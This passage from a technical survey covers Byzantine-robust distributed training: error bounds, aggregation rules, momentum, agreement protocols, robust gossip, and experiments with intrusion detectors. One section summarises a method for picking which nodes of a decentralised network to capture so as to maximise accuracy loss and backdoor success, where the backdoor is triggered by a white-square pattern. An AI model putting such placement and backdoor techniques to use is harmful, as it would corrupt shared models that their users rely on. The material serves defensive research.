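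Allouah and colleagues showed that if every honest worker's error is a convex function (one shaped like a bowl), the condition holds with B² = 2L/μ − 1, where L is the largest curvature of any honest worker's error and μ is the smallest curvature of their average error. If L is ten times μ, B² is 19. This is a worst-case value, and the smallest B that satisfies the condition may be much lower. In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) derived an alternative, B² = 2Δ²/μ², where Δ is the largest difference in curvature between two honest workers. If Δ is a tenth of μ, B² is 0.02.

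### The breakdown point

Without further assumptions about the data, Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

With B = 0, this is the familiar limit of one half. The limit falls to 1/3 when B² = 1, 1/4 when B² = 2, and 1/21 when B² = 19.

Three workers, one of them Byzantine, are enough to show why the limit is one third when B² = 1. Let G² also be 1, and suppose the workers' errors are:

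- worker 1: ½(θ − 20)²
- worker 2: ½ × 0.01 × θ²
- worker 3: ½θ²

If worker 3 is Byzantine, the best θ for the honest pair is 19.8, close to worker 1's own optimum, because worker 2's error barely changes with θ. If worker 1 is Byzantine, the best θ is 0. Both pairs satisfy the dissimilarity condition, so the server cannot rule out either case.

So far the gap between the two answers is about 20. But if worker 2's error were a hundred times flatter, worker 1 could favour 200 instead of 20, and both pairs would still satisfy the condition with the same G and B. The gap grows without limit as worker 2's error gets flatter, so G and B no longer limit the damage. This construction fails below the breakdown point, because there the condition limits how flat worker 2's error can be.

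The result also helps explain why training can fail when well under half of the workers are Byzantine. When Allouah and colleagues gave each worker images of only one digit, every method they tested failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine.

### The error below the breakdown point

Even below the breakdown point, some error is unavoidable. Allouah and colleagues proved that, for some sets of honest workers that satisfy the condition, the final model's average error must exceed the minimum by at least

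$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2 .$$

In the seven-worker example, μ = 1, B = 0 and G² = 24, so the formula gives (1/8) × (2/3) × 24 = 2, exactly the error of the best compromise. More rounds of training cannot reduce it. For 20 workers, the middle factor is:

| Byzantine workers among 20 | B² = 0 | B² = 1 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
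| 4 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 3 | no guarantee possible |
| 7 | 1.2 | no guarantee possible | no guarantee possible |

B has little effect on the unavoidable error when there are one or two Byzantine workers. When B² = 1, increasing the number of Byzantine workers from four to six multiplies that error by six, and with seven no guarantee holds.

How close a robust rule comes to this limit depends on κ. Combining the definition of κ with the dissimilarity condition gives

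$$\|F-\bar g\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa G^2+\kappa B^2\,\|\bar g\|^2 ,$$

where F is the rule's output. A small step is sure to lower the honest workers' average error if F is closer to ḡ than ḡ is long. Training can therefore keep making progress as long as ‖ḡ‖² is larger than the right-hand side, which is the same as

$$\|\bar g\|^2 > \frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}, \quad \text{provided that } \kappa B^2<1.$$

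The fraction is the error floor, the level below which the proof no longer guarantees progress. Allouah and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a robust rule reaches this floor, apart from a term inversely proportional to the number of steps. When κ has its smallest possible value for any rule, f/(n − 2f), the condition κB² < 1 becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²), and the floor becomes G² times the factor in the table.

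Known rules have a larger κ, so a wide gap remains between the error proved unavoidable and the error these rules are proved to achieve. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and B² = 1, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below 0.036G². For the trimmed mean, whose κ is at most 0.84, the proof guarantees only 5.4G², about 150 times as high. Krum and both medians have a κ of at least 1 in this case, so the proof gives no guarantee for them.

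A large κB² also slows training. In cases where the proof guarantees that the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per step, the guarantee requires a number of steps proportional to 1/(1 − κB²), which is ten times as many at κB² = 0.9 as at κB² = 0. Allouah and colleagues also saw a slowdown in their experiments, but left open whether a better algorithm could avoid it.

### Momentum removes the noise but not the differences

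The proofs so far assume that each honest worker computes its gradient on all its data. In practice workers use small random batches, which add noise with a variance of up to σ². This noise gives Byzantine workers a second way to avoid detection. In every round they can add a bias to their vectors that is too small to stand out from the noise in any one round, and the biases add up.

A server that looks at each round separately cannot reliably tell a dishonest worker's persistent bias from an honest worker's noise. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) that an error must remain with any method whose result would be the same if somebody reshuffled the workers' names before every round. To avoid this error, a method has to use each worker's history, because honest noise averages out over time and a persistent bias does not.

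Local momentum is a simple way to use this history. Instead of its latest gradient g, each worker sends a running average m of its gradients, which it updates in round t by

$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_t .$$

The momentum coefficient β, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight older gradients keep. If the true gradient stayed the same, β = 0.9 would reduce the variance of the noise to 1/19 of its original value, and β = 0.99 would reduce it to 1/199. With less noise, the honest vectors are closer together, so a Byzantine vector must be closer to them to be mistaken for an honest one.

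Older gradients were computed at older parameters, so the running average lags behind the current gradient. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that raising β brings the honest workers' averages closer together but makes them less up to date. The server must therefore take smaller steps as β approaches 1. They proved that the error can be made as small as desired for any f below n/2, provided that β and the step size are balanced correctly and all honest workers draw from the same data. They left open the case where honest workers' data differ.

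Momentum cannot remove the differences in that case. If two honest workers have true gradients of 1 and 3, their running averages settle near 1 and 3, however long they run, so the server still has the same problem as in the example with seven workers above.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, a paper from April 2026, analysed both sources of error together. Leaving out constant factors, they found that training approaches these floors for the squared gradient:

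| Source of error | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Noise from small batches | κσ²/(1 − κB²) | none |
| Differences in data | κG²/(1 − κB²) | κG²/(1 − κB²) |

For example, with κ = 0.25, B² = 1, σ² = 9 and G² = 3, noise contributes 3 and differences in data contribute 1, so momentum lowers the total floor from 4 to 1. The rest of the error shrinks at the same rate with or without momentum, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps.

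Ruan and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds. For any κ and B with κB² < 1, they constructed a learning problem and an aggregation rule with that κ for which the final error is at least of the same order as the floor in the table. Their rule makes the largest error κ allows in every round and always pushes the model in the same direction. A proof that uses only κ therefore cannot establish a substantially lower floor. A particular rule, such as the trimmed mean, may still do better than its κ suggests, but proving that would require more information about how the rule works. The lower bound of Allouah and colleagues applies whatever the server does with the workers' gradients, but it is weaker when κ is much larger than f/(n − 2f).

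### Nearest-neighbour mixing and bucketing

Since G and B come from the data, the server can lower the floor only by using a rule with a smaller κ. Two methods achieve this by averaging some of the vectors before the robust rule sees them. The first, nearest-neighbour mixing, comes from *Fixing by Mixing*, in which Allouah and colleagues also introduced κ. It works as follows:

1. For each of the n vectors, the server finds the n − f vectors closest to it, counting the vector itself.
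2. It replaces the vector with the average of these n − f vectors.
3. It applies a robust rule, such as Krum or a median, to the n averages.

In the example with 50 honest workers at −1, 50 at 1 and one Byzantine worker at 1, n − f is 100. The 100 vectors nearest to a −1 are all 50 of the −1s and 50 of the 1s, so mixing replaces each −1 with their average, 0. The 100 nearest to a 1 are all 51 of the 1s and 49 of the −1s, so mixing replaces each 1 with 0.02. The median of the mixed vectors is 0.02, close to the honest mean of 0, whereas the median without mixing was 1.

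Mixing works because any two groups of n − f vectors overlap in at least n − 2f of them, so their averages are similar when f is small. The mixed version of a false vector is also mostly an average of honest ones. If a rule has coefficient κ, Allouah and colleagues proved that the coefficient after mixing is at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

This is a large improvement when Byzantine workers are rare. With one among 100, the proved upper bound on κ for the geometric median falls from 4.1 to 0.41, low enough to satisfy κB² < 1 when B² = 1. With ten, mixing slightly raises the bound, from 5.1 to 5.4. In their experiments, mixing also helped with larger shares of Byzantine workers, and it helped the trimmed mean, whose κ is already of the best possible order. They suspect that a worst-case measure such as κ misses part of the benefit. Finding the neighbours takes time proportional to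 n²d for d parameters, about as long as running Krum.

Bucketing, an earlier method by Karimireddy and colleagues, is cheaper and uses chance instead of distances:

1. The server shuffles the n vectors at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of s vectors each.
3. It averages the vectors in each bucket.
4. It applies a robust rule to the averages.

Averaging s vectors divides the variance between honest buckets by s. But one false vector corrupts its bucket's average, so the share of bad inputs can be up to s times as large. With 20 workers, two of them Byzantine, buckets of two give ten averages, at most two of them bad. Buckets of four give five averages, two of which may be bad, and a median still works. With buckets of five, two of the four averages may be bad, and no rule can work. For Krum, Karimireddy and colleagues' proof requires fewer than a quarter of the averages to be bad,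 so it covers only buckets of two in this example.

Bucketing also helps in the example with values of −1 and 1. With buckets of two, about half of the pairs contain one of each and average 0, so the median is almost certainly 0. But a very unlucky shuffle could pair only equal values, and the median would again be 1. The guarantee for bucketing therefore holds only on average over the shuffles. Allouah and colleagues criticised this in *Fixing by Mixing* because the extra randomness remains even when every worker computes its gradient exactly. Nearest-neighbour mixing has no random step, and its bound on κ holds for every set of vectors.

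### Reaching the floor faster

Communication is often the slowest part of distributed training. In February 2026 Gaucher and colleagues found a way to reduce the number of communication rounds by treating the output of a robust rule as an inexact gradient. The inequality that gave the error floor bounds the squared error by a fixed part, κG², plus a part proportional to the squared gradient, κB²‖ḡ‖². Mathematicians have long studied optimisation with errors of exactly this kind, so many of their results carry over directly to training with Byzantine workers.

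In one such result, Gaucher and colleagues proved that an accelerated method can reach an error floor of the same order as that of ordinary robust gradient descent. Accelerated methods combine information from successive steps to make faster progress. Ordinary gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the average error, while accelerated methods need a number proportional to its square root. For a condition number of 10,000, this means 100 rounds instead of 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

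But the accelerated method tolerates fewer Byzantine workers. Ordinary gradient descent needs κB² to be below 1, whereas the accelerated method needs it to be below about one over the square root of the condition number, or 0.01 in this example. Earlier analyses of acceleration would have required κB² to be below about 0.0001.

They also proposed a method for servers that have a rough substitute for the honest workers' average error, for example from their own small dataset or a trusted client. The server does more computation between rounds, and the number of rounds depends on how much the curvature of the substitute differs from that of the true average error. When the curvatures are similar, the method can need many fewer rounds, and it avoids the stricter limit on Byzantine workers that acceleration requires. All these results assume convex errors, so they do not cover neural networks.

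### Assumptions that nobody can check during training

G and B describe only the honest workers, but the server does not know which workers those are. If it estimates the spread from all the gradients it receives, Byzantine workers can raise or lower the estimate. The condition must also hold for every setting of the model's parameters, not only those reached in training. Even in a controlled experiment on a simple model, Allouah and colleagues found tight values of G and B hard to determine and used a rough approximation.

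Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, object that the theory assumes G and B without explaining where they come from. They derive both for regression. In linear regression, G² depends on how much the honest workers' true parameters differ and on an error from limited data. The quantity that corresponds to B² is inversely proportional to the number of fresh examples each worker uses per round. With enough examples, a rule with any fixed κ works for any f below n/2.

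This does not contradict the lower breakdown point. Toso and colleagues assume that every honest worker's input data have the same variances and no correlations, so in linear regression all the honest workers' errors have the same underlying curvature. That excludes the nearly flat error of worker 2 in the three-worker example. The assumption may be reasonable if a designer knows how each worker's inputs vary and can rescale them, but the server still has to trust that the workers have done the rescaling. The analysis also requires new examples in every round, whereas a phone or a hospital usually reuses the data it has.

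The proofs about momentum also assume that the same workers stay Byzantine throughout. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* shows that if the Byzantine workers can change from round to round, no algorithm can avoid the error caused by noise. An intruder who moves from machine to machine would therefore defeat the protection that a worker's history provides.

The number of Byzantine workers, f, is also a guess, and a higher, more cautious guess lowers the guaranteed accuracy. With 20 workers and B² = 1, planning for six Byzantine workers instead of two raises the factor in the lower bound on the error from 0.14 to 3.

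A high f can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. In the earlier example, five of seven workers send 0 and two send 1, and any rule with a finite κ must output 0 if f = 2. If all seven are honest, the true mean is 2/7 but the output is still 0, so the two workers whose data differ contribute nothing to that step.

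## Proofs about training without a trusted server

The proofs for Krum, Bulyan, the medians and the trimmed mean assume a reliable server. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) calls this server a single point of failure. An intruder who captures it can replace the model, whatever the workers send. An earlier design, ByzSGD, replaces the server with several copies and tolerates Byzantine faults in up to a third of the server copies and up to a third of the workers. Nodes can also train without a server, each keeping its own copy of the model.

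Without a trusted server, Byzantine nodes can equivocate by sending different values to different nodes. Suppose seven nodes use the trimmed mean, and the five honest gradients are again 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The two Byzantine nodes send −100 to some honest nodes and 100 to the rest. The first group computes an update of 0.97 and the second an update of 1.10. Both are close to the honest mean of 1.04, so the rule works at each node, but the two groups' models move apart.

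El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that if the nodes compute gradients for different models, one node's gradient may be irrelevant to another. Averaging the models at the end is safe if the error function is convex, because the average of good models is then also good, but the average of good neural networks may not be.

Without random choices, exact agreement among the nodes on each gradient takes f + 1 rounds in the worst case, and it is impossible if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. Researchers studying training have therefore turned to approximate agreement, which keeps the nodes' models close without making them identical.

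### Approximate agreement on one number

Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, required honest nodes to end with numbers within a chosen distance of one another. Each of these numbers must also lie between the lowest and the highest honest starting value. Their protocol repeats the following round:

1. Each node sends its number to all nodes, including itself.
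2. Each node sorts the n numbers it received and drops the f lowest and the f highest.
3. From the rest, it takes the lowest number and every f-th number after it. The average of these becomes its new number.

Suppose honest nodes A, B and C hold 0, 4 and 12, and a fourth node, D, is Byzantine and sends each of them something different:

| Node | Old number | Number from D | Numbers kept | New number |
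|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −100 | 0, 4 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| C | 12 | 100 | 4, 12 | 8 |

The distance between the highest and lowest honest numbers has fallen from 12 to 6. It at least halves in every later round, whatever D sends, because the lists of any two honest nodes differ only in D's entry. After ten rounds it is at most 0.012. With 100 nodes, ten of them Byzantine, the distance shrinks at least eightfold per round.

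Approximate agreement still needs n > 3f, but it does not need a time limit on message delivery. Dolev and colleagues' asynchronous version required n > 5f, which Abraham, Amit and Dolev later reduced to n > 3f.

The nodes may still agree on a poor value. If D sends −100 to everybody, A, B and C all adopt 2 at once, and if it sends 100, they all adopt 8. The honest mean is 5.3, but both results lie within the honest range, so both are valid.

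### Vectors in the convex hull

Nodes could agree on a vector by running this protocol separately for each coordinate, but *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) showed that the result may not be a valid set of probabilities, even if every honest node starts with one. For example, three honest nodes may hold (⅔, ⅙, ⅙), (⅙, ⅔, ⅙) and (⅙, ⅙, ⅔). With one Byzantine node, they may agree on (⅙, ⅙, ⅙). Every coordinate lies within the honest range, but the coordinates add up to ½ instead of 1.

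Vaidya and Garg therefore required the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to 1. For three points, the hull is the triangle with those points as corners. The result then has any property that all these averages share. For example, if the entries of each honest vector sum to 1, so do the entries of the result.

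But the number of nodes must then grow with d, the number of coordinates. In a synchronous network, Vaidya and Garg proved that exact agreement requires

$$n \ge \max\big(3f+1,\ (d+1)f+1\big).$$

In an asynchronous network, approximate agreement requires

$$n \ge (d+2)f+1.$$

Mendes and Herlihy independently obtained the asynchronous bound in 2013.

For d = 3 and f = 1, the synchronous formula requires five nodes. With only four, the vectors could form the corners of a pyramid with four triangular faces. Any one node could be Byzantine, and a valid result must lie in the triangle formed by the other three nodes' vectors, so it would have to lie on all four faces. The faces have no point in common, so no valid result exists.

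In an asynchronous network, even five nodes are too few, because one may stay silent. Suppose the other four again hold the corners of a pyramid. Each knows that its own vector is honest but must allow for a lie from any one of the other three. It can therefore choose only a point on all three faces that meet at its own corner, and the only such point is the corner itself. No node can move, so the four never get closer together.

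When there are enough nodes, the synchronous protocol works as follows:

1. The nodes use an agreement protocol for each coordinate of each vector, so that all honest nodes hold the same n vectors.
2. Each node forms the convex hull of every possible group of n − f vectors.
3. By a fixed rule, it chooses a point that lies in all these hulls.

At least one group contains only honest vectors, so the chosen point is valid. Tverberg's theorem guarantees that such a point exists when n is at least (d + 1)f + 1.

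For a model with a billion parameters, tolerating one Byzantine node would take 1,000,000,002 nodes in a synchronous network and one more in an asynchronous network, where messages have no time limit. Seven nodes that must tolerate one Byzantine node can agree in this way on vectors of at most five numbers, or four if the network is asynchronous. In *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) therefore call the method "only of theoretical interest" for their purposes.

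Recent work has made agreement in the convex hull faster but has not removed this limit. *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls* (Melnyk, 2026) gives a protocol that halves the radius of the smallest ball around the honest vectors every two rounds. The previous best protocol needed about ten rounds to halve the distance between those vectors. The new protocol still needs more than (d + 1)f nodes, or (d + 2)f in an asynchronous network.

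Dotan, Stern and Zohar (2022), in *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement*, need only n > 3f, but they assume that nodes can check whether another node's input is acceptable. This is hard to check when the input is a gradient computed from that node's private data. Cambus and colleagues instead require each coordinate of the result to stay within the range of the honest nodes' values. They prove that their result is within a factor of 2√d of the best possible approximation to the geometric median of the honest vectors, where d is the number of parameters. For a billion parameters, that factor is about 63,000.

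### Averaging agreement

Training does not need a point in the convex hull. With a trusted server, it is enough for the update to be close to the honest mean, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues built their definition on this. Let x be the honest nodes' starting vectors and y their final vectors, with x̄ and ȳ as the means. Let Δ be the largest distance between two honest nodes' vectors. A deterministic protocol achieves averaging agreement with constant C if, for any whole number N that the nodes choose,

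$$\Delta(y)\le\frac{\Delta(x)}{2^N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\bar y-\bar x\|\le C\,\Delta(x).$$

The first condition is agreement, which the nodes can make as close as they like by choosing a larger N. The second limits how far Byzantine nodes can shift the result, and changing N does not tighten this limit. The final vectors may lie outside the convex hull, so the minimum n no longer depends on d.

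El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that collaborative learning, their name for training without a trusted node, is equivalent to averaging agreement. One half of the proof turns any protocol for averaging agreement into a training method. All honest nodes start with the same parameters and repeat these steps:

1. Each node computes a gradient on a batch of its own data.
2. The nodes run averaging agreement on the gradients, with an N that grows slowly as training proceeds.
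3. Each node updates its parameters with its own result.
4. The nodes run averaging agreement with N = 1 on the parameters themselves, which at least halves the distance between their models.

The last step prevents small differences from adding up. Let K be the largest possible difference between two honest nodes' true gradients at the same parameters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the models end up as close together as desired, with the length of the honest nodes' average gradient at most about CK. K is another measure of heterogeneity, stricter than G because it depends on the two honest nodes that differ most. If all honest nodes draw from the same data, K is zero and a simpler method makes the gradient as small as desired.

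The other half of the proof turns a training method into a protocol for averaging agreement. Each node uses the squared distance between the parameters and its starting vector as its error. The average error is then lowest at the mean of the honest starting vectors, so training brings every node close to that mean. Any limit on averaging agreement is therefore also a limit on training. For asynchronous networks, El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that averaging agreement is impossible if n ≤ 3f, and that C cannot be smaller than 2f/h when each of the h honest nodes waits for h vectors per round.

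They also gave two protocols, each close to one of these limits. In minimum-diameter averaging, each node drops f of the vectors it received so that the rest lie as close together as possible, then averages the rest. The nodes repeat this with their averages until the averages are close enough to each other. A false vector can be included only if it is near the honest ones. This protocol needs n ≥ 6f + 1.

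The other protocol needs only n ≥ 3f + 1. It uses reliable broadcast, in which nodes relay what they have heard before accepting it, so no two honest nodes accept different vectors from the same sender. A further exchange ensures that any two honest nodes have at least n − f vectors in common. Each node then takes the trimmed mean of every coordinate, and the nodes repeat the whole procedure. The protocol's constant is 4f/√h, which is larger than necessary by a factor that grows with √h.

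For 100 nodes, the formulas give these values of C:

| Byzantine nodes among 100 | Lower limit for any protocol | Proved for minimum-diameter averaging | Proved for reliable broadcast with trimmed means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 4.2 |
| 16 | 0.38 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 30 | 0.86 | no guarantee | 14 |

Minimum-diameter averaging's guarantee is much better when Byzantine nodes are rare, but it weakens quickly near the protocol's limit of 16. A constant of 14 is very weak because it allows a shift 14 times the greatest distance between honest vectors.

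In a large network, searching every possible group is as impractical for a node as for a server. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a fast alternative for nodes that trust their own data. Each node drops the f vectors furthest from its own and averages the rest. This gives nearly the same constant when Byzantine nodes are rare, but it requires n ≥ 7f + 1.

If messages arrive within a known time limit, the two main protocols need only 4f + 1 and 2f + 1 nodes. No protocol with unsigned messages can work with as few as 2f + 1, so the second result depends on signatures or some other way to prevent equivocation.

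### Networks in which nodes hear only their neighbours

So far every node has been able to send messages to every other. In large networks, each node usually has only a few neighbours and averages its parameters with theirs in every round. This method is called gossip, and the intrusion detectors of Toulouse and colleagues used it to average their scores. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) notes that a single Byzantine node in a plain gossip network can drive the parameters of all honest nodes to any values.

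*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) makes gossip robust by limiting each neighbour's influence. Let b be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours an honest node may have. Each node subtracts its own vector from each neighbour's and shortens any difference longer than the 2b-th largest to that length. It then adds up the differences and moves a small step in the direction of the sum.

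Suppose a node holds 5, its neighbours send 4, 6, 7, 8 and 100, and b = 1. The second-largest difference is 3, so the node treats the difference of 95 as 3. With a step size of 0.1, it moves to 5.8, whereas without the limit it would move to 15.

How many Byzantine neighbours a network can tolerate depends on how well the honest nodes are connected to one another. Gaucher and colleagues measure this by the algebraic connectivity μ of the honest network, which is what remains when the Byzantine nodes are removed. μ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that has each node's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for every link. It is zero if the honest network is disconnected, h if all h honest nodes are linked to one another, and only about 0.1 for 20 nodes in a ring.

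They proved that no guarantee based on b and μ alone is possible unless

$$2b<\mu,$$

and that their own rule works if 4b < μ. In a network where everybody is linked to everybody, these conditions mean that fewer than one third and fewer than one fifth of all nodes are Byzantine. For the 20 honest nodes in a ring, the theory offers no protection even if each has at most one Byzantine neighbour.

An example with three groups of ten nodes illustrates the limit. Each node is linked to everyone in its own group and to two nodes in each of the other groups. Nodes in the first group hold 0, nodes in the second hold 1, and nodes in the third are Byzantine, sending −1 to the first group and 2 to the second. Here b = 2 and μ = 4, so 2b is not below μ. A node in the first group receives 1 from two outside neighbors and −1 from the other two. It cannot tell which pair is honest, so moving its value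 in either direction might take it further from the honest mean. The second group has the same problem. Larger groups would not help, because the other nodes in a group have no additional information about which outsiders are honest.

The theorem does not mean that every network with 2b ≥ μ fails, and Gaucher and colleagues point out that other measures of network shape might give better guarantees for particular networks. Their conditions do not depend on the number of parameters, because they require only that the honest vectors move closer to the honest mean on average, not that they stay in the convex hull.

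Even when the conditions hold, more rounds of gossip do not always bring the nodes closer to the right answer. Each round reduces the disagreement between honest nodes but also lets Byzantine nodes shift the honest mean further. With 100 nodes all linked to one another, two of them Byzantine, the proof limits the total squared shift to 39% of the original spread. In a sparser network, where the ratio of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue to the largest is 0.1 instead of 1, the limit is ten times as high for the same value of b/μ. The honest nodes could then agree perfectly on a result further from their original mean than their starting vectors were on average.

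### Where Byzantine nodes do the most harm

Whether a network satisfies the condition 4b < μ can depend on which of its nodes are Byzantine. If every node is linked to every other, an attacker gains nothing by choosing particular nodes, but in a sparse network the choice matters. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, September 2026) gives an attacker a way to choose them.

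Their score for a set of nodes measures how much of the honest nodes' averages comes from that set, directly or through other nodes, over all of training. Computing it requires only a map of the network and the number of rounds. The attacker first picks the node with the highest score, then keeps adding whichever node raises the joint score the most. This spreads out the captured nodes, because two nodes that influence the same neighbours raise the joint score less than two that influence different ones.

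Gabrielli and Tolomei tested the method on networks of 50 nodes, five of them Byzantine, which learned to recognise handwritten digits with plain averaging. In one attack, the Byzantine nodes added a large fixed error to their models. In another they planted a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a small white square appears in the picture. The results depended on the shape of the network:

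| Network | Accuracy lost, random nodes | Accuracy lost, chosen nodes | Backdoor success, random nodes | Backdoor success, chosen nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense core with a sparse periphery | 13 points | 21 points | 17% | 61% |
| A few heavily connected hubs | 14 points | 21 points | 20% | 60% |
| Links only between nearby nodes | 15 points | 21 points | 32% | 49% |
| Evenly linked groups | 20 points | 21 points | 41% | 45% |

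Simply capturing the nodes with the most links worked well in networks with hubs, but worked no better than capturing random nodes when links existed only between nearby nodes. Gabrielli and Tolomei report that their own choice of nodes remained effective when the honest nodes used robust aggregation. Many earlier tests placed Byzantine nodes at random or in arbitrary positions, so they may have overestimated how well the defences work against an attacker who knows the network.

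### The cost of communication

A worker with a trusted server sends one vector per training step and receives one. Averaging agreement takes many more messages. For 100 nodes, ten of them Byzantine, the formulas of El-Mhamdi and colleagues give 14 rounds of minimum-diameter averaging on the gradients at the thousandth step, and two more on the parameters. If the model has a billion parameters of four bytes each, every node sends 4 gigabytes to each of the 99 others in each round, for a total of about 6.3 terabytes per step. This much traffic would especially hinder training over the internet.

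El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured the slowdown with models of up to 23 million parameters and ten nodes, using protocols set to tolerate one Byzantine node. Compared with plain averaging among peers, minimum-diameter averaging was at most 1.7 times slower when all nodes drew from the same data, and almost three times slower in the version that allows their data to differ. Reliable broadcast with trimmed means was more than ten times slower. They had not optimised their software, and the baseline already included the overhead of sending every vector to every node.

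Gossip reduces the communication in each round because a node with five neighbours sends only five vectors, however large the network is. But information takes more rounds to spread, and a sparse network tolerates fewer Byzantine neighbours.

Giskard, a protocol from June 2026, instead organises the nodes into a tree of small committees. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, designed it for up to a million nodes, of which fewer than a quarter may be Byzantine. It also keeps each node's update secret, since updates can reveal private training data. The protocol approximates the coordinate-wise median by a series of counts:

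1. The committee at the top of the tree announces a trial value for each parameter.
2. Each node answers 1 if its own value is at or below the trial value and 0 otherwise. It splits the answer into shares for the members of a committee, who can learn the answer only if enough of them combine their shares.
3. The committee checks that the hidden answer is 0 or 1, adds up the answers it has received without revealing them, and passes the total up the tree in the same hidden form.
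4. The top committee adds a little random noise to the final count, so that it reveals hardly anything about a single node. If more than half of the nodes answered 1, the next trial value is lower, and otherwise it is higher.

Each count halves the range in which the median can lie, so ten counts narrow it by a factor of about a thousand. A Byzantine node can change each count by at most one, however extreme its value. Random selection makes it very unlikely that a quarter or more of any committee is Byzantine, and the committees need only grow in proportion to the logarithm of n.

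For a fixed number of parameters and counts, the most data that any node must send and receive grows like log³n in Giskard, compared with n log²n if a single committee does all the work and n² if all nodes take part in the secret computation. Touat and colleagues calculate that with a million nodes, 1% of them Byzantine, Giskard reduces the load on the busiest node by a factor of 722 compared with a single committee. Total network traffic is slightly higher.

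The busiest node still has to handle an enormous amount of data. With 10% Byzantine nodes, it handles 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 nodes and 1.99 terabytes in a network of a million. With 20%, the committees must be much larger, and the figure for a million nodes rises to 3.09 petabytes. The researchers estimated these figures with a model based on their software, not by running a network of that size. The figures cover computing the median for a single parameter. At one gigabit per second, transferring 1.99 terabytes takes more than four hours. The amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so even a model with a million parameters would require about two exabytes, or two million terabytes, for one update.

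## Experiments on joint decisions by sensors, intrusion detectors and AI agents

Toulouse and colleagues measured how much harm one dishonest detector can do when intrusion detectors repeatedly average their scores. They simulated networks of 9, 10 and 25 detectors and ran each 1,000 times. About half of the runs used records of normal traffic, and the rest used records of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic. Each detector calculated one score for "attack" and one for "normal" and averaged both with its neighbours' scores. It raised an alarm if the final attack score was high enough compared with the normal score.

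In every run, one randomly chosen detector added 0.5 to its attack score in each round. This is small compared with the honest scores, which lay between −20 and −55, but the additions accumulate because averaging spreads the scores among the detectors without changing their total. With nine detectors, the average attack score rises by about 0.06 per round, and after 100 rounds it would be more than 5 too high. Because the scores are logarithms of probabilities, an attack would then look more than a hundred times as likely as it should.

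Without a defence, the networks raised an alarm in every run, whether or not there was an attack. This happened even with 25 detectors, only one of which was dishonest.

Toulouse and colleagues tested two defences. In outlier detection, each detector marks neighbours whose scores differ from its own by more than a threshold, which shrinks as the scores converge. It disconnects a marked neighbour if most of the detectors near both of them have marked it too. In model-based detection, each detector also simulates the whole network, predicts what its neighbours should send next and disconnects a neighbour that departs from the prediction. The share of wrong decisions was:

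| Network | No liar | One liar, no defence | One liar, outlier detection | One liar, model-based detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 9 | 1.4% | 48% | 7.4% | 1.9% |
| Grid of 9 | 1.6% | 50% | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| Grid of 25 | 0.1% | 50% | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| Random links, 10 detectors | 1.6% | 52% | 6.5% | 1.0% |

Both defences found the dishonest node every time, but sometimes only after it had shifted the result. Outlier detection needed more rounds to do so, which explains its higher error rates. All its errors were false alarms, whereas model-based detection also missed up to 15 attacks per 1,000 runs. Differences of about one percentage point mean little, because each figure comes from a different random set of cases.

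Faster detection took more computing time. Outlier detection multiplied it by 4 to 27, and model-based detection by 18 to 141. The single dishonest node in these tests behaved in the same simple way every time. Several dishonest nodes could support one another in the vote on which node to disconnect, and Toulouse and colleagues expect that detecting several of them with the model-based method would take too much computation for such networks.

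Another simulation included a detector that ignores its neighbours and repeats one fixed number. All the honest detectors gradually move to that number, so they agree perfectly on the dishonest detector's number.

*Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks*, the 2015 paper that gave the condition for blinding such a network, proposes that each node adjust the weight it gives each neighbour, rather than either trusting it fully or disconnecting it. The node sets these weights by learning from earlier data how its neighbours' readings are distributed. However, a detector that reports honestly during the learning period can earn a high weight and send false readings afterwards.

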